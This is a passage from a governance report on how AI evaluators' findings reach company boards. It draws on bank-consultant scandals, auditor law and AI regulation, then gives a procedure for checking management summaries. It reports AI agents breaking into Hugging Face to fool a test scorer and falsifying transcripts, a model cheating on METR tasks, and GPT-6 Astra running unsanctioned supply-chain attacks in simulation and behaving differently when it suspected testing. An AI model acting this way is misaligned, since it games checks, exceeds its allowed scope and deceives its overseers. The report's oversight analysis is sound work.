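They recommend taking concerns first to the officer, then to the board if they are serious or unresolved, and to a government body in exceptional cases. This is a sensible way to deal with inaction but a poor way to deliver results, because somebody has to judge a concern serious or unresolved before the directors hear of it. In the example, management could say in good faith that it had resolved the problem, since only 4% of attempts succeeded with safeguards on, and nobody would escalate the 60% figure. Unless the evaluator is there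 continuously, it may not learn until its next visit whether the developer fixed anything.

It is better to separate delivery of findings from escalation. The board should get every report that bears on a limit it has set, regardless of what anyone thinks of the result. Escalation is for cases where the board has the report but nobody acts on it.

Unlike an evaluator, a regulator may be able to investigate and order changes. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the evaluator give the regulator a tailored, largely unredacted report, and that the contract define beforehand which findings justify this, such as a likely breach of the law or an imminent threat to safety. They expect some developers to be less willing to host evaluators who might report to a regulator.

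How much a governing body learns depends heavily on who sends it the material. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned an independent one, and would keep sharing information with the attorney general's office. No court has tested the allegation. If it is accurate, then when the developer chooses what to send, even a regulator with a subpoena can end up with roughly what the public has.

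Sending the report to everyone at once also has drawbacks. A mistake in the draft, like the one METR's investigators made about an agent's name, reaches the directors before the developer can point it out. Directors may also not read a long technical document. Both problems are fairly easy to address. The developer can send its corrections to the same people under its own name, so the directors see both the original claim and the objection. The evaluator can write the one-page summary itself and include the limit and both results.

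### What bank consultants changed before the regulator saw it

The best-documented evidence on who receives findings first comes from banking. Between 2013 and 2015 the New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), the state's bank regulator, penalised three consultants over reports on banks' compliance with money-laundering rules and US sanctions. Each consultant worked for the bank it was examining, and the bank could comment on drafts before the regulator received the final version.

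The earliest case concerned Standard Chartered, a British bank that had agreed to have an independent consultant review the money-laundering controls at its New York branch. It hired Deloitte Financial Advisory Services, which did the work in 2004 and 2005. According to Accounting Today's *New York State Suspends Deloitte FAS from Bank Consulting for a Year*, Deloitte removed an anti-money-laundering recommendation from its final report, mainly because the bank objected. The recommendation dealt with "cover payments", transfers between banks in which the message could omit the customers involved.

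In June 2013 Deloitte agreed to pay $10 million and to stay out of consulting at state-regulated banks for a year. The penalty also covered a separate breach, Deloitte's sharing of other banks' confidential information with Standard Chartered. Investigators found no evidence that Deloitte had helped Standard Chartered launder money, according to Associated Press' *NY regulators fault Deloitte’s bank consulting* (2013).

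PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) went further for Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi, which had hired it to review past transfers involving countries under sanctions. In May 2008, eleven months into the twelve-month job, PwC learned that the bank had told its staff to strip wire messages of details that would have triggered sanctions alerts. This cast doubt on whether PwC had complete data. In its draft report for regulators, PwC wrote that it would have done the review differently had it known at the start. At the bank's request, PwC deleted that warning and wrote instead that the instructions would not have affected the completeness of the data.

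Corporate Crime Reporter's *PriceWaterhouseCoopers Unit Fined for Improperly Altering a Report* lists the other cuts. PwC removed most of its discussion of the stripping, a translation of the instructions that referred to "enemy countries", and several forensic questions it had thought necessary. It also removed a section explaining that special characters in the messages, as in "SUD#AN", had made its own filter miss transactions. That last cut is the most similar to what an AI evaluator might face, because it hid a weakness in the test. A developer could similarly ask an evaluator to remove a line saying that the tests used an out-of-date version of the model.

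PwC agreed in August 2014 to pay $25 million, and its advisory unit accepted a 24-month suspension. Posner (2014) notes that DFS had apparently found no violation of law. The bank paid $315 million that November for pressuring PwC, on top of an earlier $250 million for the transactions, according to DW's *Bank of Tokyo Mitsubishi fine* (2014).

The third consultant, Promontory Financial Group, marketed its independence as part of its service. Lawyers for Standard Chartered hired it in April 2010 to identify the bank's past dealings with parties under sanctions, and it earned $54.5 million from the project. Its staff later testified that if a client asked for changes, they would correct a wrong city or adjust a font size but never alter the substance. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Investigation of Promontory Financial Group, LLC* (2015) quotes emails that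 contradict this testimony.

| Consultant | Wording in the draft | Wording after the change |
|---|---|---|
| PwC | "Special Instruction", a term that mattered to regulators | "Written Instruction" |
| Promontory | Whether the bank processed payments so as to "hide information" or "evade sanctions screening" | Whether it treated them "differently" from other companies' payments |
| Promontory | Transactions that "should be called to the attention of authorities" | Transactions that "may be of interest to the authorities" |
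| Promontory | "The 77 non-u-turn payments fell into 3 categories" | "Categories identified in Amendment Analysis" |
| Promontory | "New Potential Violations" | "Highlights of Changes", and in the final report no heading at all |

US rules at the time exempted certain "u-turn" payments involving Iran, so an informed reader could tell from the draft heading in the fourth row that 77 payments might have broken the law. The new heading was too general to show this.

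Many of these edits are defensible individually. The bank's lawyers argued that "violation" was too close to a legal term used by the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions, and that a consultant shouldn't make legal judgements. That is reasonable, though the same lawyers later wrote to that office that Promontory had worked to identify potential violations. But the changes all favoured the bank, and that pattern is hard to see from any single edit.

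Promontory also removed the names of certain branches, and the volume and value of the dollar payments they had sent to New York, after the bank warned that US authorities might ask further questions. It kept a timeline for the bank's Jersey office, where potential violations were falling, but omitted timelines for Dubai, where they had risen more than eightfold between 2001 and 2004. A former associate testified that the bank's lawyers were bound to push back on anything that made the bank look bad. In an email during the project, a senior analyst described the priority as finishing without jeopardising the relationship with the bank.

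DFS relied partly on Promontory's work when it settled with Standard Chartered for $340 million in 2012. A monitor appointed under that settlement found failures in the bank's transaction monitoring that the bank had not disclosed, and the bank paid another $300 million in 2014. DFS did not show that Promontory's edits had lowered the first penalty, so their effect remains uncertain.

On 3 August 2015 DFS announced that it intended to refuse Promontory access to confidential supervisory information until further notice. This came close to a ban, because virtually all consulting at regulated banks requires such information (Banking Finance Law Daily, 2015). Promontory disputed the findings and accused DFS of "regulatory overreach" (Zagaris, 2016). The two sides settled fifteen days later. Under the agreement (New York State Department of Financial Services, *In the Matter of Promontory Financial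 Group, LLC*), the firm paid $15 million and took on no new work requiring that information for six months. It also conceded that "in certain instances" it had not met the department's current requirements for consultants.

These cases show how long a softened report can go unnoticed. The penalties came about eight years after Deloitte's work, six after PwC's and four after Promontory's, even though DFS could demand emails and take sworn testimony. An evaluator usually has neither power, and a board deciding on a model release has weeks at most. Because DFS pursued three firms it suspected, the cases can't show how often consultants soften reports.

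### Keeping a record of changes

DFS responded mainly by asking for records and regular contact. Deloitte had to meet with DFS monthly and keep a list of every recommendation that a bank failed to adopt, according to Better Markets' *Deloitte Pays New York $10 Million Penalty, Halts Service* (2013). Financial Planning's *New York Temporarily Bans Deloitte from Financial Consulting* reported that DFS planned to require all independent consultants to adopt Deloitte's reforms, including provisions against tampering. Promontory promised to document any change it made to a report for DFS at the suggestion of a client or the client's lawyers.

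An AI evaluator can start now to log every change the developer requests and send the log to the board with the report. Each entry gives the date, the person who asked, the old wording, the new wording and the evaluator's reason for agreeing or refusing. Part of an entry might read, "Company counsel asked us to replace 'above the limit of 50%' with 'results by configuration'. We declined." Knowing that the directors will read the log gives the developer a reason not to request such changes.

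An evaluator that wants to please its client may leave requests off the list, especially those made by telephone, as one of the requests to Promontory was. Sending the first full draft to the board's committee on the same day as to management deals with this problem, because the directors can compare that draft with the final report without relying on anyone's notes. The list also omits changes the evaluator made without being asked, and DFS found that Promontory had made some. Only another expert who examines the evidence can do much about those changes.

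### How a financial auditor gets past management

US law gives company auditors a way to bypass management, but it covers only audits of financial statements. PwC therefore had this option when it audited a listed company's accounts, but not when it worked as a consultant at Bank of Tokyo-Mitsubishi.

Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company's audit committee, made up of independent directors, has been responsible for appointing, paying and overseeing the outside auditor, who reports directly to the committee. The auditor must also tell the committee which alternative accounting treatments it has discussed with management and which one it preferred, so directors learn of a disagreement even if the company uses the treatment management prefers.

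Under Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, which Congress added in 1995, an auditor that finds signs of an illegal act must work out whether one probably occurred. If so, it must inform management and make sure that the audit committee knows, unless the matter is clearly inconsequential. The auditor must then report its conclusions to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, senior management has not taken proper remedial action, and the auditor expects this failure to force it to resign or depart from its standard report.

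If the board receives the auditor's report on a Monday, the company has until the end of Tuesday to notify the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and give the auditor a copy of the notice. If no copy arrives, the auditor must send its own report to the SEC by the end of Wednesday, even if it resigns. The law shields the auditor from private lawsuits over its conclusions in such a report, and the SEC can fine an auditor that wilfully fails to send one.

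This works partly because the company must report the problem to the SEC before the auditor has to. The auditor doesn't need to decide whether to break a client's confidence, because the law requires disclosure and the client knows this when it hires the firm. But the conditions are narrow. A company can hide a great deal that is neither illegal nor material to its accounts, and Section 10A would not have covered the softer wording in the table above.

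An AI evaluator has few of these protections. Management usually hires it, so no committee of independent directors has to hear from it. "Material" has no agreed counterpart in AI evaluation, although a limit that the board set before testing would serve quite well. The evaluator is typically bound by a confidentiality agreement that no statute overrides, and in most places no regulator expects its report. It also has much less leverage, because a listed company needs audited accounts, while a developer can usually release a model that no outsider has approved.

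A contract can supply some of what is missing. A board committee can commission the evaluation itself, which needs no change in the law, and can meet the evaluator without management in the room. The evaluator can also have a deadline of its own. For example:

- The evaluator sends its report to the committee's chair and the safety officer at the same moment.
- The chair confirms receipt within two business days, and the committee records its response before the company releases the model.
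- If no confirmation comes, the evaluator may write to every director. If the company releases the model without a recorded response, the evaluator may say publicly that it delivered a report on a limit set by the board and received no answer.

The public statement reveals no confidential details, so a developer would find it hard to object on security grounds. But it is much weaker than a report to the SEC, and a developer could decline to sign such a clause. An evaluator can do some of the check afterwards. Charnock and colleagues list board minutes and records of deployment decisions among the documents that embedded evaluators might review, and an evaluator can use these to tell whether the directors saw its figure.

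### What AI rules and company policies require

Existing rules mostly oblige developers to arrange outside evaluation. They go into much less detail on who must receive the results.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring delivery of outside evaluators' findings. Under the July 2025 text, each signatory uses outside evaluators and sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, by the time it puts one of its riskiest models on the market. The Model Report includes any available reports from the outside evaluators, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow.

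So a regulator should normally get the evaluator's own words, which is an improvement on a system card. The confidentiality exception is worrying because the developer's own non-disclosure agreement can create the obligation that keeps the report out. An evaluator can close this gap with one line in the contract stating that nothing in it prevents either side from giving the full report to the AI Office. Because the developer sends the file, the evaluator should also ask for a copy of what went into it.

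The EU Digital Services Act covers very large online platforms and search engines, not AI models as such, but it handles redaction better than most AI rules do. Each platform pays for a yearly independent audit, sends the report to the European Commission and its national regulator, and later publishes it. The platform may cut confidential or security-sensitive passages from the public version, but it must then give the authorities the complete version and its reasons for the cuts, so officials can compare the two. However, the auditor reports to the platform first, so the law doesn't expose changes made while the report was a draft.

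Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to undergo a yearly compliance audit and to publish a framework describing, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Because the audit covers compliance and doesn't test the model, an auditor could confirm that a developer had followed its published procedures without mentioning the 60% figure. But if the developer committed in its framework to sending every outside evaluation to the board in full, the auditor could check whether it had done so.

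The 2025 versions of two California bills dealt largely with who may assess AI systems. Under SB 813, the state would approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and under AB 1405, AI auditors would enrol with a state agency. Such rules can keep out unqualified or compromised evaluators, but they don't by themselves put an evaluator's report before a company's directors. California bills can change substantially before they become law, so anyone relying on either bill needs its latest text.

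The White House accord does not specify how outside reviews should run, so a company that signed it could keep its pledge while sending every report only to management.

The developers' own frameworks don't even firmly commit them to hiring an evaluator. Charnock and colleagues quote Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks as providing for outside evaluation "as appropriate", and OpenAI's as providing for it "when available and feasible".

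OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee made up of board members. In September 2024, the company made the committee an independent oversight body and announced that company leadership would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases and that it could delay a release. As described, the committee has the authority to act on the results but hears them from the executives whose release it might delay.

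At Anthropic, the corresponding bodies are the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can appoint directors. Under the company's October 2024 policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model could go ahead. Before acting on their decision, they shared it with both bodies, along with the underlying capability report and any outside feedback. Sharing these documents is better than giving a briefing, but the directors and trustees received them with a decision that management had already made. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. An evaluator working with either company should ask for the current procedure in writing and have its own report named in it.

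### Employees as a channel

Some of what a board needs to know will never be in an evaluator's report. Employees know which test runs the company dropped and what management told the directors. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to interview staff, partly because comparing the formal account with employees' experience makes it harder to withhold something important. They also warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to places where evaluators can't see them.

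That warning became more pressing on 1 October 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research when they investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni has said he also worked on investigating it.

Two of the three researchers say OpenAI told them they were fired over their contact with outsiders. Korbak wrote that he had heard, verbally and without details, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to third-party safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property,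 which he denies. Wang, the third researcher, said the stated reason was her access to an executive's email, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. She said she had once needed the access for work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

OpenAI denies that it punished anyone for raising concerns. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers had described. The company told NPR that each researcher had violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

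Later that month, Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* carried a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI suspected the researchers of telling an outside safety researcher about its internal model designs. OpenAI's security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had used disappearing messages with that person. The three said they had never received a written explanation of what they had allegedly mishandled. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* adds that the inquiry reportedly began after a September article about the design of the model Astra, which OpenAI treated as a possible leak.

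None of this shows who is right. Disappearing messages are consistent with both a leak and ordinary caution about privacy. A company can reasonably protect information about its model architecture, and Anthropic excluded that subject from what its staff may share with METR. But OpenAI has not publicly identified anything the researchers passed on, so outsiders cannot check its account.

The three also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify withdrawing from outside evaluation. It has not withdrawn altogether. On 22 October it disclosed a pilot that had embedded researchers from METR and Redwood, although METR said that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. In November OpenAI named four outside assessors. The effect on the remaining staff is harder to observe, because an employee who decides not to mention something to an evaluator leaves no record of that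 decision.

Legal protection for this kind of contact is incomplete. SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI, protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a grave danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over them or over the problem. Large developers must also offer these employees an anonymous internal channel and pass what comes through it to officers and directors every quarter. This gives staff a legal route to the board that management can't easily block. But the law doesn't list outside evaluators as protected recipients, so an employee who tells METR about a missing test run has less protection under it than one who tells the attorney general.

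Evaluators' employees need protection too. Charnock and colleagues propose letting them report serious safety risks or wrongdoing to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or from the evaluation organisation they work for. Employees need protection from their own organisation because an evaluator that hopes for more work also has a motive to keep its staff quiet. They concede that such protections could expose developers to more liability, and that it is hard to set practical limits on what evaluators may report.

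The dismissed researchers' letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees made the more modest request that the company set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the quality of those rules a key early test of whether OpenAI could undo the damage. One starting point is Anthropic's arrangement with METR, under which employees are to share information except in listed categories. A developer could add that staff may answer an evaluator's questions within the agreed scope through a channel that both organisations can log, and that an honest mistake about a category is not grounds for dismissal. If the company still wants to dismiss someone over contact with an evaluator, the board committee that receives the evaluator's reports should see the written reasons first.

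## Checking a summary against the evaluator's own figures

A board that receives both management's summary and the evaluator's report will often find different numbers for the same test, all of them correct. Before the directors vote, somebody has to compare the two documents and work out what each number counts, which takes more patience than technical skill. The committee's secretary, an internal auditor or an outside adviser can do this, but the person who drafted the summary shouldn't.

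### The procedure

The obvious way to check a summary is to look up each of its figures in the full report. This catches wrong numbers but misses absent ones. In the running example the 4% would pass, because it is in the evaluator's report. It is better to start from the governing body's limit:

1. Write out the limit in full. Here it is half of the 50 tasks, each solved at least once in four attempts, with safeguards off.
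2. Find the figure in the evaluator's report that answers it, then look for the same figure in the summary. If it isn't there, nothing else in the summary can make up for it.
3. Mark every figure in the summary and every word that replaces one, such as "low", "rarely" or "improved". Trace each to a passage in the report.
4. Compare the two on the seven points in the table below.
5. Ask the drafter about every mismatch, and pass on to the directors any that the drafter doesn't correct.

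| Compare | Question to ask | In the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | What does the number count? | The summary counts attempts; the limit counts tasks |
| Denominator | Out of how many, and did anything drop out? | 200 attempts, 400 attempts or 50 tasks |
| Test condition | Which safeguards, tools, settings and time did the model have? | Safeguards on in the summary, off in the limit |
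| Model version | Did the evaluator test the model that the board is deciding on? | The logs name the version; the summary doesn't |
| Uncertainty range | How far could the figure move if someone repeated the test? | About 46% to 72% of tasks; the summary has no range |
| Comparison | What stands next to the figure, and who chose it? | A share of attempts stands next to a limit on tasks |
| Caveats | Which of the evaluator's warnings are still there? | None |

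The range in the table is a standard 95% interval, which treats the 50 tasks as a random sample of the things a criminal might ask for. For 30 of 50 tasks, it runs from about 46% to 72%, so its lower end is below the limit. The limit refers to these 50 tasks, and the model solved 30 of them, so it crossed the limit even though management might argue that it did so by chance. A passing result of 23 tasks would have a range of 33% to 60%, and few managers would ask the board to hold the release because the upper end was above the limit. The summary should print the range whether the model passes or fails.

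Evaluators can have good reasons to leave a run out of the total. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the results of a test in which models tried to take over a simulated company network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs, and that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut a twelfth short. "Every completed run" and "11 of 12" are both accurate. Leaving out the twelfth run is fair, since the model didn't cause the interruption, but a summary should mention it, because "completed" could also be used to exclude runs that somebody stopped when they were going badly.

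The caveats on that test matter more than the missing run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, that no human or AI defenders responded to the attack, and that a mistake in the network's setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. An official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. A board paper that read "Astra takes over hardened company networks every time" would give the score but omit the caveats and the warning.

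The choice of comparison can make the same result look large or small. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks taken from the work of the company's own staff. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour 34 times and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. "About half as many flags" sounds like a big improvement, while "a fall from 0.135% to 0.063% of tasks" sounds like a small change in something already rare. The card gives the ratio in its overview and the rates further in, where it also reports that Astra was flagged more often than Sol for one kind of behaviour, searching for credentials. Someone who checked only the ratio would find it correct and miss that exception.

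The checker should also note the date of each document. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after release, OpenAI revised Astra's health scores in the card because it had found a misconfiguration in the tests. A summary drafted in the first week of September would have matched the card at the time but given the wrong health scores.

### Three true sentences about a crossed limit

Suppose management in the example drafts its one-line summary three times. The evaluator's figures haven't changed: 60 successes in 200 attempts with safeguards off, covering 30 tasks, and 8 successes in 200 attempts with safeguards on.

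| Sentence in the draft | Where it comes from | Points on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| "The model succeeded in 4% of attempts" | 8 of 200, safeguards on | Measure, test condition |
| "The model succeeded 17% of the time on average" | 68 of 400, both conditions together | Measure, denominator, test condition |
| "96% of attempts failed" | 192 of 200, safeguards on | Measure, test condition, comparison |

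The 17% average doesn't describe any real situation, because nobody will use a model with its safeguards half on. Reporting it seems more candid than reporting either of the other two figures, since it includes the bad run, but it also depends on how many attempts the evaluator happened to make in each condition. If the evaluator had made 800 attempts with safeguards on, at the same 4% success rate, the average would have dropped to 9% without any change in the model.

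"96% of attempts failed" restates the 4% success rate in a way that makes the safeguards look nearly perfect, because readers will tend to compare it with 100%. But the failure rate is a poor guide to whether the model is within the board's limit. With safeguards off, 70% of attempts also failed, yet the model solved 30 of the 50 tasks. The board presumably set its limit in tasks because a criminal who fails three times and then succeeds still gets what he wanted.

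A reader can quickly check all three drafts, without arithmetic, by rewriting the limit as a sentence with a blank: "With safeguards off, the model solved __ of 50 tasks within four attempts." None of the drafts contains a number that fits the blank.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In the invented case, one figure is clearly enough to answer the board's question. METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a harder case because METR doubted all of its own figures.

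The disputed figure is the 50% time horizon, which METR states in hours of skilled human work. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that those hours don't measure how long the model can keep running.

The three estimates come from three ways of scoring Sol's cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task ruled out. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic software setup.

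| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimate | 95% range | What the figure tells a board |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | What the model can do within the rules |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Very little, since several of the long tasks then have no data |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure | What the model might get done by any means, if nobody objects to the means |

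The range in the middle row runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work. METR also noted that the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

A drafter could truthfully cite METR for either figure, quoting 11 hours to make the model look safe or 270 to make it look impressive. If a summary has room for only one, 11 hours is the better choice, because METR uses the same method for other models, which makes comparison fairer. But a board worried about an AI agent getting round its restrictions should care a good deal about the attempts this method marks as failures, because a model that cheats its way through a long task has shown that it is capable and that it will break rules.

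METR also concluded that Sol's capabilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, and that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. A careless summary could attribute the conclusion to the time-horizon test, so the checker should trace conclusions, as well as figures, back to their evidence. Here, it would be true to write that "an independent evaluator found no significant advance", but some of the supporting evidence came from the developer.

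An honest summary fits in three sentences: "METR estimates 11 hours by its standard method (95% range 5 to 40). It does not consider this figure robust, because the model cheated often, and other ways of scoring give 71 or more than 270 hours. METR judges from other evidence, including scores we supplied, that the model is not significantly beyond the state of the art."

### 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3

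GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ because of the harness, the program that shows the model each state of a game and passes its moves back. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. The Standard harness is deliberately plain, is the same for every developer's models, and carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations so that earlier work isn't lost. Depending on how much reasoning was allowed, Astra scored from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness and from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

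Both scores compare Astra's performance with a human baseline and reward using few actions, so they are not the share of games it solved. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve all the games, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public ones. A director who read 62.7% as a failing mark would miss that it is above this estimated human average.

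OpenAI opened its launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, with the higher figure, writing that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The results table lists this beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, OpenAI ran Astra with its own harness and changed two settings to better match real-world performance. The 62.7% figure is in neither the opening text nor the table.

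The 7.8% for Sol came from the Standard harness, according to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. With that harness for both models, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, roughly an eightfold gain rather than the almost thirteenfold gain in the launch table. Astra far outscores its predecessor either way. But the mismatched comparison was the one that spread, and TNW acknowledged that its own launch coverage had repeated it without mentioning the harness. If technology journalists leave out a footnote on launch day, a board secretary condensing the same page probably will too.

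OpenAI has a serious argument for its choice of harness, which it made in July, before Astra came out. ARC Prize's plain harness dropped the oldest messages when the record grew long and discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work the game out again each time. Customers don't use the model that way. When OpenAI changed those two settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize accepts that its harness measures how models compare through the same minimal interface, while OpenAI's measures how well a model does with the tools its developer built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both results and labels each one.

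Here the developer preferred the larger number, but in a test of dangerous capabilities it has reason to prefer the smaller one, which a plain harness can produce. If ARC-AGI-3 had tested bioweapons skills, "62.7% on the standard harness" would have reassured the board, when it needed to see the 99.9%. So for any figure that bears on a limit, the checker should ask whether a better harness would have raised it and whether the evaluator tried one.

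### Two reports on the Hugging Face break-in

A governing body sometimes has two full accounts of the same events instead of a report and its summary. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published its account of how its agents broke into Hugging Face, and METR and Redwood Research published theirs, written on the terms described earlier. Forlini (2026) compared the two accounts in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

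| Subject | OpenAI, 37 pages | METR and Redwood, 91 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Period | From before the attack to the days after it | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| How OpenAI found out | It didn't know for about a week, and its monitoring had failed to alert staff | Outside the agreed scope |
| Why the agents did it | Very hard, possibly impossible test problems, with large budgets for reasoning | Mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it |
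| The agents' messages and reasoning | A hypothetical example of a message | Many quoted or paraphrased passages |
| What OpenAI changed afterwards | Better monitoring and stricter isolation of models under test | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI disclosed in its report that it had missed early signals, which it admits could have triggered a faster response. That is probably the most important fact for a board overseeing the company, but METR's scope excluded it. METR and Redwood's report explains far better what the agents were after. It found that they could already produce answers to the test within hours and attacked mainly to find out how to make those answers look legitimate, whereas many press accounts had described an attempt to steal the answers.

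OpenAI's report doesn't include the prompt its researchers gave the agents, which matters because instructions can make a model more or less likely to overstep. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may not regard changes to the prompt as an important security measure; the company didn't answer her question about it. She also notes that the report includes no code and none of the real messages that OpenAI staff had shown at a security conference three weeks earlier. Such omissions aren't evidence of concealment, but they are worth a question from the board.

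METR and Redwood disclosed that their data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. They also had so much data that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said were often unreliable. A summary of their findings should include both warnings.

The denominators are easy to confuse. About 700 agents took part in the attack, which is 58% of the roughly 1,200 that used the secret message board but at most a few percent of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. Its analysis covered only agents that had used the board, so a summary saying that 7% of OpenAI's agents falsified their records would be wrong.

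A board shouldn't count agreement between the two reports as two independent confirmations, because the transcripts and messages came from OpenAI, and OpenAI based its report partly on METR and Redwood's investigation. Even good press coverage is no substitute for the original reports. Forlini writes that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July. The agreed period began on 26 June, although almost all the transcripts date from 7 July onward. The error is small, but a checker working from the article would have repeated it in the board's papers.

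### AISI's findings on Astra beside OpenAI's documents

Before Astra's release, AISI tested whether the model would stay within its instructions during a difficult cybersecurity exercise. The test ran in a simulation where internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In some runs Astra carried out a supply-chain attack, trying to get malicious code into software that other people use and that was not part of the exercise. Nobody was harmed, because everything happened in simulation.

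Three public sources describe this behaviour or something close to it, and they give very different impressions.

On the launch page, OpenAI calls Astra its "most aligned model". As evidence it cites its own test, built after the Hugging Face break-in, which checks whether a model facing a very hard or impossible problem will attack something outside its assigned target. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. The page's alignment section does not mention AISI's result.

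Section 8.8 of the system card reports that Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't say whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. The section also includes AISI's observation that Astra often asked for permission and sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply. It has no figures for earlier models. The card's opening overview lists seven points as the most important things to know about the launch's safety. AISI's finding is not among them, but one of the seven is that Astra is better than Sol at staying within its authorised scope.

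AISI published its own account, "GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations", on 28 September, and stressed that Astra carried out such attacks more often than previous OpenAI models. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such activity.

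| Test and source | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's out-of-scope test, launch page | 0% | 48% |
| OpenAI's out-of-scope test at maximum reasoning effort, system card | 0% | 55.4% |
| AISI's simulation, system card | 12%, or 0.4% with explicit instructions | No figure |
| AISI's simulation, as reported by Help Net Security | 29.2% | 6.3% |

Astra looks much safer than Sol in the top half of the table and much worse in the bottom row. Both results can be true because the tests differed. OpenAI planted two tempting targets close to the exercise, while AISI's simulation offered what looked like the whole internet. OpenAI warns in the card that a zero on its test provides limited evidence about other tasks. A summary that read "Astra stays within its scope better than its predecessor" would be accurate for one test and wrong for the other, so the directors would need to see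 both results.

The 12% and the 29.2% are harder to reconcile. They may come from different runs or versions of the simulation, or AISI may have counted different things, since the 29.2% covers only completed attacks. The published accounts do not explain the difference. A checker should report both figures with their sources and ask AISI how they relate, rather than average them or assume that the later figure corrects the earlier one.

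None of this establishes why the overview left the finding out. OpenAI published the card 25 days before AISI's post, and the comparison with Sol may not have existed yet. The overview does disclose some bad news, that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor. OpenAI also included AISI's main caveat, that Astra often considered the possibility that it was in a simulation and may act differently outside one. Apollo Research found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. OpenAI included Apollo's caveat that its low rates were not substantial evidence either way, because Apollo had only three days and the model often remarked that it was being tested.

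The body of the card preserved the evaluators' warnings quite well, but the overview left out AISI's finding, which the body had included. The first check is to compare the overview with the body, because a busy director may read only the overview.

### Does wording move expert readers?

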